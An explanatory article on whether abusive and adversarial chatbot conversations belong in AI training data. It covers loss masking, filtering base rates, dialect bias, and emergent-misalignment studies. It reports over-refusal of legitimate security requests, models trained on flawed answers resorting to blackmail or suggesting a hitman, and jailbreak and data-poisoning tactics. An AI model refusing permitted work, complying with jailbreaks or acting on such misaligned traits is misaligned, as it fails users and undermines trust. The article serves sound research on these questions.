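# Whether abusive and adversarial user conversations should be excluded from AI training data

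## How a conversation with a chatbot becomes training data

Companies that run AI chatbots train new models partly on people's conversations with current ones. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of the privacy policies of six US developers, found that all six do so by default. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists ChatGPT conversations among the possible sources for that model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats that users sent in as feedback or otherwise allowed the company to use.

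Some of these conversations are abusive, meaning that the user insults or degrades the model or other people, or persistently asks for harmful material. Others are adversarial, meaning that the user deliberately tries to make the model break its rules or learn something wrong. Whether companies should exclude such conversations from training depends a good deal on what "training" means. A company can use one conversation in at least seven ways, and only some of them teach the chatbot to write anything.

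### The stages of training

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other writing. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early predictions are largely random, but after millions of sentences the model favours words such as "right" or "around". Training works by lowering the loss, a measure of how poor the predictions are.

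A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations that contain the answers the developer wants. In preference training and reinforcement learning, it trains on judgements about which of two answers is better or how high a score an answer deserves.

### From the log to the training set

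Suppose a user writes, "Convert 5 miles to kilometres, you useless machine," and the chatbot answers that five miles is about eight kilometres. The provider logs both messages. What it may do with them depends first on the user's settings. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down makes the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. An automated system or a human reviewer may also flag the conversation as a possible breach of the provider's usage policy, and separate rules often apply to flagged conversations.

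The next step is to remove personal details. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes software that separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. This process doesn't remove the insult, because it doesn't identify anyone.

The fullest public account of the remaining steps is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company built 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logged millions of interactions with the characters, far too many to use. It first applied privacy and safety filters, then grouped the remaining prompts by similarity and dropped near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusted the sample so that at least 10% were opening exchanges and no single character supplied more than 3%. Annotators read the resulting sample and answered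 questions about the quality of a reply, ranked alternative replies, or rewrote poor ones. They always checked for false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request.

The safety filter ran before the sampling, so an abusive conversation that failed it never reached an annotator. Meta also added separate internal safety data to its fine-tuning mix. The remark about the useless machine might pass or fail such a filter, depending on where the company sets the threshold. Christakis (2026) found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that every provider in the study reserves the right to have people read conversations.

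A conversation that is kept after sorting can become pretraining text, an example answer for fine-tuning, or a source of preference and reward signals. It can also be used to train refusals or a safety classifier, as part of a test set, or in an investigation that involves no training.

### Producing a text and responding to it

In ordinary pretraining, every token counts towards the loss. If a developer fed in the miles conversation as plain text, the model would learn to predict all of it, including "you useless machine". This could happen, since an Anthropic notice on model training lists users' chats among its sources and allows their use at any stage, including pretraining.

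Fine-tuning usually works differently. The developer marks which tokens belong to the user and which to the assistant, and multiplies the loss on the user's tokens by zero. The technique is called loss masking:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the user's. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "useless" in the user's message. The mask keeps that token out of the loss. Without the mask, it would add about 3.9, and training would make the model more likely to predict the insult. If the model then assigns a probability of 0.6 to "eight" in the answer, that token adds about 0.5 to the loss, and training makes the right answer to this rude question more probable.

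*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) already applied this method to ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, computing the loss only on the assistant's parts. The usual reasons, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), are that the model should learn to answer and that computing the loss on prompts can lead it to memorise them. The same rule holds in reinforcement learning, where *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns developers to count only the tokens the model generated, since rewarding it for anything else trains it on text it had no control over.

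*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still reads a masked user message, which affects both its prediction of the answer and the changes to its parameters. A model can therefore learn to respond to abuse without learning to write it, because it trains on a good assistant's replies to hostile messages.

The content of the assistant's answer also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues put four-digit codes in the answers of a fine-tuning set. When the user's message also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and barely memorised it, but when the message left it out, they could memorise it after only a few repetitions. If this carries over from codes to insults, an answer that quotes the user's insult mostly teaches the model to copy, and training on an insult the assistant came up with itself is more serious.

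Masking is also optional. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats it as one setting among many and proposes giving prompts and answers separate weights. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), masking the prompts slightly lowered the average score, from 39.4 to 38.7. A developer who looks only at such scores might well leave users' words in the loss, so it matters whether a company masks them.

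A version of the technique also exists for pretraining, where the text may not be divided into user and assistant turns. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran a toxicity classifier over each sentence. They gave the tokens of toxic sentences either no loss or a penalty that grew with the probability the model assigned to them. The toxic sentences stayed in the context while the model learned to predict the harmless text after them, and the model became better at recognising toxicity without writing more of it.

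Masking the user's message protects only against what the user wrote. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. When one succeeds, the harmful material is in the assistant's turn, where the loss applies. If that turn contains instructions for making a weapon, the model is still trained to produce those instructions, though not the prompt that obtained them.

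### Keeping, replacing or rejecting the logged answer

The developer also has to decide what to do with the chatbot's answer. In the conversation about miles, the answer can stay because it is correct and calm, and it shows the model how to deal with a rude customer.

If the chatbot gave a hostile reply or complied with a jailbreak, the developer could keep the user's message and replace the reply. Meta's annotators wrote some replacements by hand, and the company produced others by rejection sampling. In this method, a model generates several candidate replies to a logged prompt, a second model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept only the users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, and had a different model write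 every answer.

The old answer can also stay in the data as an example of what not to do. Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were renewed attempts that contained some feedback on the previous answer. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in the light of that feedback, discarded rewrites that scored worse than the original, and trained on the remaining pairs by direct preference optimisation. Leaving aside a summary of the user's tastes that they also supplied, training raises this quantity:

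$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The conversation so far is $x$, the rewrite is $y^+$ and the original answer is $y^-$. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the model responds to the preference. Training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original answer, so a harmful $y^-$ is in the training data, but as the answer the model learns to disfavour. Jin and colleagues mention jailbreak attempts as input that needs careful handling but still carries valuable information, although they did not set out to study attacks.

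### Ratings, refusals, classifiers and tests

Users supply judgements as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how to turn the presence or absence of a heart reaction into a reward signal. Meta tried several signals for its AI characters, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user carried on talking within ten minutes. It selected training examples using only predictions of a thumbs up and of a continued conversation, because the other signals were less reliable. *WildReward* (2026) takes its signal from the user's next message. It analysed 10,000 exchanges and found that the feedback in these messages was useful but sparse and noisy.

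Abuse makes user feedback noisier. An angry message after an answer may mean the answer was bad. But in the miles conversation, the insult came before the answer and had no bearing on it, so a system that treated hostility as a low rating would penalize the model for a correct conversion.

Refusal training trains the chatbot itself on harmful requests, each paired with the refusal or safe answer that the developer wants. The user's messages matter far more for this than the chatbot's original reply.

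A safety classifier is a separate model that scores messages or answers for harm and can block or flag them. It is trained on labeled messages and outputs a score, so training it on insults does not teach it to insult anyone. Anthropic, for example, says it may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team.

Developers use test sets to measure a model without changing its parameters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking about 1.3 million conversations stripped of identifying details and replacing the old answers with new ones from newer models. The company then counted 20 kinds of undesired behaviour and compared the rates with those seen after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Models often recognise artificial tests, but real conversations are harder to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 classed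 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of some traditional evaluations. A developer who removed every hostile conversation from such a test would learn less about how the model treats hostile users. Developers also have to keep the test conversations out of training, as Meta did, or the model could score well simply by having seen them.

Finally, a company can study a conversation without using it to train or test a model. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports using AI models to search past chats for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then to determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Some users are rude for no reason, but a filter that removed every angry conversation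 would also remove some of the best clues to the model's faults.

### The four options

People debating these choices often reduce them to "exclude" or "include", but "exclude" can mean deleting a conversation or only keeping it out of the chatbot's training, and "include" can mean training on a corrected version or on the unedited log. A provider can treat conversations differently and combine some of the options. For instance, it can train a classifier on a jailbreak and then train the chatbot on the same prompt with a refusal attached.

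1. Delete the conversation. It then trains no model, enters no test and supports no investigation.
2. Keep it out of the chatbot's training but use it for safety tools, such as classifiers and test sets, and for investigations. This rules out refusal training on the conversation, since refusal training changes the chatbot.
3. Keep it in the chatbot's training with a corrected answer or a label, so that the model learns a better response or learns to avoid the original one.
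4. Keep it as it is, with the logged answer as something to imitate and, if the developer does not mask the loss, the user's words as well.

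## Which conversations count as abusive or adversarial

A provider could treat each kind of hostile conversation differently, but in practice one filter often covers them all. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of 100,000 conversations from WildChat, began by dropping every conversation tagged adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate real users on only the non-toxic part of a later WildChat release, so its training sample lacked most of the nastiest users. These filters may suit the two studies, but the conversations under such a tag differ too much for a single decision about whether to train a chatbot on them.

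### Five kinds of conversation

The most familiar kind of abuse is aimed at the model. The user calls the chatbot useless, swears at it or threatens it, though the request itself may be as ordinary as converting five miles to kilometres. A conversation is also abusive when the user expresses hatred of other people, for example by writing that an ethnic group is vermin or asking the chatbot to write it. The assistant can ignore an insult and answer the question, but going along with the hatred would harm people outside the conversation.

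A request for help can be harmful because of the answer it seeks, such as a phishing email or instructions for making a nerve agent, even if the wording is civil. Such a conversation becomes abusive when the user persists, typically by asking again after a refusal.

A jailbreak attempt is adversarial because the user is trying to overcome a refusal, for instance by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or by claiming authority they don't have. These attempts usually include a harmful request, so one conversation can be both abusive and adversarial.

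Some users try to teach the model something false, and care more about influencing the next model than about the answer they get now. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes several types of such users, called trolls, for a set of experiments on robust training. One type labels every message safe, and another writes only unsafe messages and labels them safe. On a current chatbot, the equivalent might be a user who gives a thumbs up to wrong answers. That conversation may contain nothing rude, in which case a toxicity filter would not catch it.

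Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tested how well a single detector handles this mixture. They compared two detectors on the 1.5 million user messages in the 777,453 English conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. One detector was a list of phrases typical of insults, threats, jailbreaks and other pressure on the assistant. The other was OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier with labels such as harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

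The phrase list and the tool's harassment and hate labels agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Jailbreaks often contain no toxic words, so the tool tended to miss them. It also flagged many messages that asked for a racist joke or story, in which the user wanted toxic text but wasn't attacking the chatbot. Of 223 messages that only the tool had marked as harassment or hate, just 18 targeted the chatbot. A provider that used such a tool to remove abuse of its chatbot would mostly remove messages that didn't attack it.

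### Hard cases

All of these definitions turn on what the user is doing, and a filter has only the words to go on.

Suppose a woman writes that her husband calls her a worthless cow and has threatened to kill her, and asks what she should do. The conversation is not abusive, because she is only reporting his insult and threat, but a classifier that scores the words could easily flag it. Chatbots' safety training causes a similar problem. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two small Llama models to pick out themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence, and found that the models' guardrails erased a substantial part of the men's accounts.

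Conversations with people in a suicidal crisis are harder to classify. When someone repeatedly asks which dose would be lethal, the conversation literally meets the definition of abusive because the user is persistently asking for harmful material. But the label is a poor fit, since the user is the person at risk and the most important thing for a model to learn from the conversation is how to respond well. OpenAI's moderation tool has a separate label for self-harm, which would let a provider handle these conversations differently from misuse. Whether a company should train on such private conversations is a separate question.

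A novelist may need a villain who threatens people and uses slurs. Zeng and colleagues counted fiction, quotation and translation as false alarms, since the user is not speaking in their own voice. That seems right for insults and hatred, but it doesn't work for harmful help, because a bomb recipe is just as usable when a character reads it out. Role-play is also a well-known way to jailbreak a model. For fiction, the test is whether the answer would still be dangerous without the story.

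Security researchers use the same vocabulary as attackers. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, and 11.6% of those without that explanation. Removing the explanation from the same requests lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models have learned to associate the claim with attacks. The study tested chatbots' refusals, and newer models may do better, but a filter that flags conversations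 because they resemble attacks would have the same weakness. The text alone may not show who is asking, so a provider might need outside evidence, such as a verified account.

A moderator who pastes in a hateful post and asks whether it breaks a forum's rules is trying to remove hatred, but filters are poor at distinguishing such requests from abuse. Zeng and colleagues checked 76 messages that matched their phrases for hatred of a group, and only one expressed the user's own hatred directed at the assistant. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate speech, and missed much of the hatred that avoided slurs and the names of groups.

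The reverse problem is a polite request with a harmful aim. A user might write, "Could you please draft a short news report that our town's water is poisonous? Thank you!" when the water is fine. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several safety classifiers on 669,280 requests for misinformation. Two older ones typically flagged under 10%, while newer versions mostly flagged 30% to 50%. A single request like this doesn't count as abuse, because abuse of this kind requires persistence by definition. But the fake report would be as bad an example for a model to imitate as one a user extracted with threats.

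### How common they are

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and human review among the methods the company uses to look for violations, but gives no counts. Most figures therefore come from public collections of conversations.

The main datasets of user conversations are LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, and the WildChat releases. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), WildChat-4.8M's publishers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from the full set and kept 3.20 million. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathers 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through a link, the latest from October 2025.

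An older sample comes from Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) opened to adults in the United States on a public website. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages poor, a category that included off-topic and nonsensical messages. They judged 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, rude or inappropriate.

| Conversations | Who or what marked them | Share marked | Source |
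|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's moderation tool | 5.4% of conversations | Zheng and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English only | Moderation tool or phrase list | 5.0% of user messages | Zeng and colleagues |
| WildChat | OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% of user messages | Yan and colleagues |
| WildChat-4.8M, full set | The publishers' toxicity filter | 32% of conversations | *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* |
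| ShareChat | OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.9% of user messages | Yan and colleagues |
| ShareChat | Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier | 4.1% of user messages | Yan and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3 | Crowdworkers | 13% of human messages | Ju and colleagues |

These rates are hard to compare because one bad message is enough to mark a whole conversation, which makes rates per conversation higher than rates per message. Zeng and colleagues, for example, found bad messages in 6.8% of conversations, though only 5.0% of all messages were bad.

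The datasets also have different kinds of users. Ai2, the institute behind WildChat, warns that its service attracted mainly technical users and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic chats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that WildChat over-represents heavy users and contains a lot of automated traffic, in which the same template recurs with different text. The 32% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary users. ShareChat probably has the opposite bias, since people choose which conversations to make public and may well leave out embarrassing ones.

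The moderation tool flags mostly sexual content. Zheng and colleagues report that, of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 were labeled sexual, 21,167 harassment, 9,499 violence, 3,591 hate and 863 self-harm. A conversation can have several labels. They also found many harmful conversations that the tool missed.

Abuse of the chatbot itself is much rarer. Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the flagged messages, then corrected the totals for false alarms. They estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreat the assistant. Only 11.5% of the profanity matches they checked were real hostility towards the assistant, which would lower the profanity rate from 0.79% of messages to about 0.09%. Matches for jailbreak phrases were correct 82.4% of the time and make up about 0.35% of messages, but many are duplicates, with only 2,199 different texts among the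 6,403 matches. The estimate also leaves out messages that both detectors missed. A human reader checked 29 unflagged messages and found four that should have counted. Neither detector looks for attempts to teach the model something false, so these figures don't show how common those are.

A provider can't assume that another company's rate of user harassment applies to its own chatbot. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations containing user harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Much of this gap was present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mostly reflects differences in who uses each model.

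Jailbreaks and aggressive demands are most common in the first message, while insults and threats increase as a conversation goes on. Hostile messages followed 3.16% of the assistant's apologies and 1.66% of its other replies. Apologies may annoy people, or they may just be a sign that the conversation was already going badly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an efficient way to filter training data is to remove duplicates and then screen opening messages. This would catch many prepared attacks but keep conversations in which users lose patience later and may have justified complaints.

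Enforcement figures are more recent but count accounts rather than conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The description of the newer figure covers breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, while the older one mentions only the usage policy, so the increase doesn't mean that abuse grew sixteenfold. Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

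### What a filter removes

When harmful conversations are rare, even a good filter can remove more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations (1%) are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 removes 9,000 harmful conversations and 19,800 harmless ones. Only about 31% of the conversations it removes are harmful, and 1,000 harmful ones remain in the data.

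In general, if $b$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then the harmful share of what it removes is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

If 5% of conversations were harmful, 70% of the same filter's removals would be correct. If 0.1% were harmful, only about 4% would be. For 90% of removals to be correct in the original example, the filter would have to flag no more than about one harmless conversation in a thousand.

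This may be good enough for cleaning a training set. The harmful share of the remaining data falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the provider keeps 98% of its harmless conversations. The errors matter more if the provider treats the removed conversations as a collection of attacks, because more than two thirds of them are harmless.

A second check can reduce the number of harmless conversations excluded by mistake. The filter flagged 28,800 conversations, few enough for a slower, more thorough model to review. If that model confirms 90% of the harmful ones and only 10% of the harmless ones, 8,100 harmful and 1,980 harmless conversations remain flagged, making the flagged set 80% harmful. However, another 900 harmful conversations go back into training. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requiring both detectors to agree had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Hostility towards the assistant made up 35.0% of the messages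 that both flagged, compared with 8.1% of those that only the moderation tool marked as harassment or hate.

### Who is wrongly flagged

Losing a random 2% of the harmless conversations would do little damage, but some people's conversations are more likely to be excluded than others'.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in standard American English. Adding a comparable amount of misspelling to the standard prompts did not produce the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unusual text. The gap varied by dialect and was close to zero for Indian English. Another filter missed more of the toxic prompts when they were written in dialect. These filters read text, as a chat filter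 does, although the prompts were requests for pictures rather than chat messages.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews earlier findings that harmful-content detectors flag African American English disproportionately and that pretraining filters remove much of it. The dialect accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets. A provider that drops flagged chats could make this worse, because its next model would be trained on even fewer examples of how speakers of the dialect write to chatbots.

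Some developers now use language models to label toxicity, but *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that these models tend to treat the word "you" as a sign of hostility. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". False alarms increased with every "you" in a comment. The study used comments from web discussions. If the bias carries over to chatbot conversations, it could cause many false alarms, because users often address a chatbot as "you", including when they thank it.

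### Conversations that Claude ends

Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have also been able to end chats in Anthropic's consumer apps in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, as Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains. Claude may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. The user can't write any more in that conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

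The main reason is the model's possible welfare. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but regards the feature as an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks and showed what the company calls apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. This happened mainly when users persisted after repeated refusals.

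Anthropic drew no conclusion about training data in its announcement. The welfare argument would support one only if learning from a record of abuse were also bad for a model in the way that receiving the abuse might be. Ending a chat doesn't necessarily keep it out of training, because Anthropic invites users to report surprising endings through its feedback buttons and may train on the chats they send.

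## The argument that harmful conversations make a worse model

The main argument for exclusion is that a company that trains on harmful conversations gets a worse chatbot. It rests on five premises:

1. Models reproduce the kind of text in their training data.
2. Harmful conversations contain behaviour that nobody wants a chatbot to reproduce.
3. The damage can spread beyond the topic of the conversation.
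4. Later safety training hides the behaviour without removing it.
5. Harmful conversations add little that cleaner data lack.

If all five premises were true, a developer would lose almost nothing by dropping these conversations and would avoid damage that is hard to repair. Some have good evidence, but much of it comes from data quite unlike logs of a chatbot responding patiently to an angry user.

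### Copying the training data

Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016, is the best-known example of a chatbot picking up its users' language. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues ran a controlled test of how training text affects a model. They continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a sample of about 150,000 web documents, using non-toxic text for one copy and toxic text for another. Each model was then given sentence openings from the web and wrote 25 continuations of each, which an automated classifier scored for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic.

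| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The extra text greatly raised or lowered toxicity, depending on its content, but the model trained on the clean documents still wrote something toxic in response to 59% of toxic prompts. One reason may be that GPT-2's original pretraining had already included a good deal of toxic text. GPT-2 was also only a text predictor, with no training as an assistant.

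*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a dataset with only 1% toxic conversations made a chatbot toxic. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported fine-tuning the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training set of OLMo 3, an open model. After training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. It didn't pick up these traits from OLMo's original answers, so the answers must have made the difference.

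In an earlier update, Google DeepMind reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. At least for Gemini, then, a logged answer used as a fine-tuning example enters training at a stage that shapes those traits.

Deleting the bad examples may not remove the behaviour. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes an attempt to trace seven of OLMo 3's behaviours to particular training documents. For six of them, removing the 10% or 25% of documents that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing documents at random. The same methods did work on a mixture of harmless chats and risky financial advice, where the bad behaviour had a distinct source. Open abuse by a chatbot may also have a distinct source, since it is easy to spot, but a habit of giving in to persistent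 users could have sources spread thinly over thousands of conversations.

### The assistant's side of the conversation

Fine-tuning on a hostile conversation usually trains the model to imitate only the assistant's turns. Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, calls training on whole chat transcripts, without masking the user's words, by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research. When the user's words are masked, the question is whether the assistant did anything that a future model shouldn't copy.

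A successful jailbreak is the worst case, because its log shows an assistant complying with a harmful request. The log of a failed jailbreak can contain the same prompt followed by a clear refusal, which the developer would want the model to repeat. A filter based only on the user's message removes both logs.

Some logs contain both good and bad replies. A user may ask for harmful instructions five times and receive four refusals before the assistant provides them. All five replies count towards the loss, so the model learns to refuse at first and give in later. A developer could keep the refusals by removing the last reply. The developer would also need to check the refusals, because the assistant may have turned down a legitimate request, as chatbots did with some of the students defending computer systems.

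A company that trains a new model on its old model's refusals may also pass on some of the old model's unrelated faults, even if the refusals are correct. Google DeepMind's team identified 89 of its 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset, that Gemini or OLMo had refused. When the researchers used Gemini's answers for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest, the trained model resorted to blackmail more often. The results are preliminary, and the team doesn't know which features of the answers carried the trait.

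### Damage that spreads

The most worrying evidence about bad answers comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and published the fullest account in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

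As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user said they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

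In the control groups, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Another group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. Someone who slips a flaw into an innocent user's program looks malicious, while someone who supplies a flawed example on request does not.

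When a jailbreak succeeds in user logs, the user asks for something harmful and gets it, which is closer to the control groups than to the hidden security flaws. Training on such logs should make a model more compliant with harmful requests, which is bad in itself, but the *Nature* results give little reason to expect the model to start suggesting that users hire hitmen. The conversation most like the insecure code is one in which a polite user asks a reasonable question and gets dangerous advice, and an abuse filter would let it through.

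Later work makes the control groups less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models that had learned from insecure code written at the user's request. GPT-4.1 behaved well on the ordinary test questions. When the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class, similar to the notes in its training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

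Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so.

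Wang and colleagues' explanation for the spread is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice then rewards imitating a villain, because that makes bad advice more probable. Villains do other bad things too, so the model starts to behave badly in general.

The toxic persona feature also activated strongly on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. This is a reason to test successful role-play jailbreaks separately from plain harmful requests, though it doesn't prove that training on the jailbreaks would cause broad misalignment.

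Most experiments on emergent misalignment have used synthetic data, so it is hard to know how well their results would carry over to real logs. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text by human authors, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which comes closer to ordinary use, found that a small proportion of biased users in human-AI interactions was enough to make a model significantly less honest.

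### How much bad data it takes

A real fine-tuning set consists mostly of good answers, so the share of bad ones matters. To measure the result, researchers usually have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, $a_i$, and for coherence, $c_i$. Under the rule that Epifano uses, the rate of misaligned answers is

$$\frac{\text{number of answers with } a_i < 30 \text{ and } c_i > 50}{\text{number of answers with } c_i > 50}$$

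Nonsense doesn't count either way. Other studies use different questions and stricter or looser scoring, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Study | Bad data | Share of the fine-tuning set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Mild misalignment |
| Epifano | Bad medical advice | 50% | 28.5% of answers misaligned |
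| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | 20% | GPT-4o: under 0.4% misaligned on ordinary questions, 22.3% with instructions to format the answer as code |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Misaligned examples | 1% | Dishonest behaviour |

The results for insecure code suggest that harmless data can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers in the code format when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active with just 5% bad data, even though the model still passed their tests.

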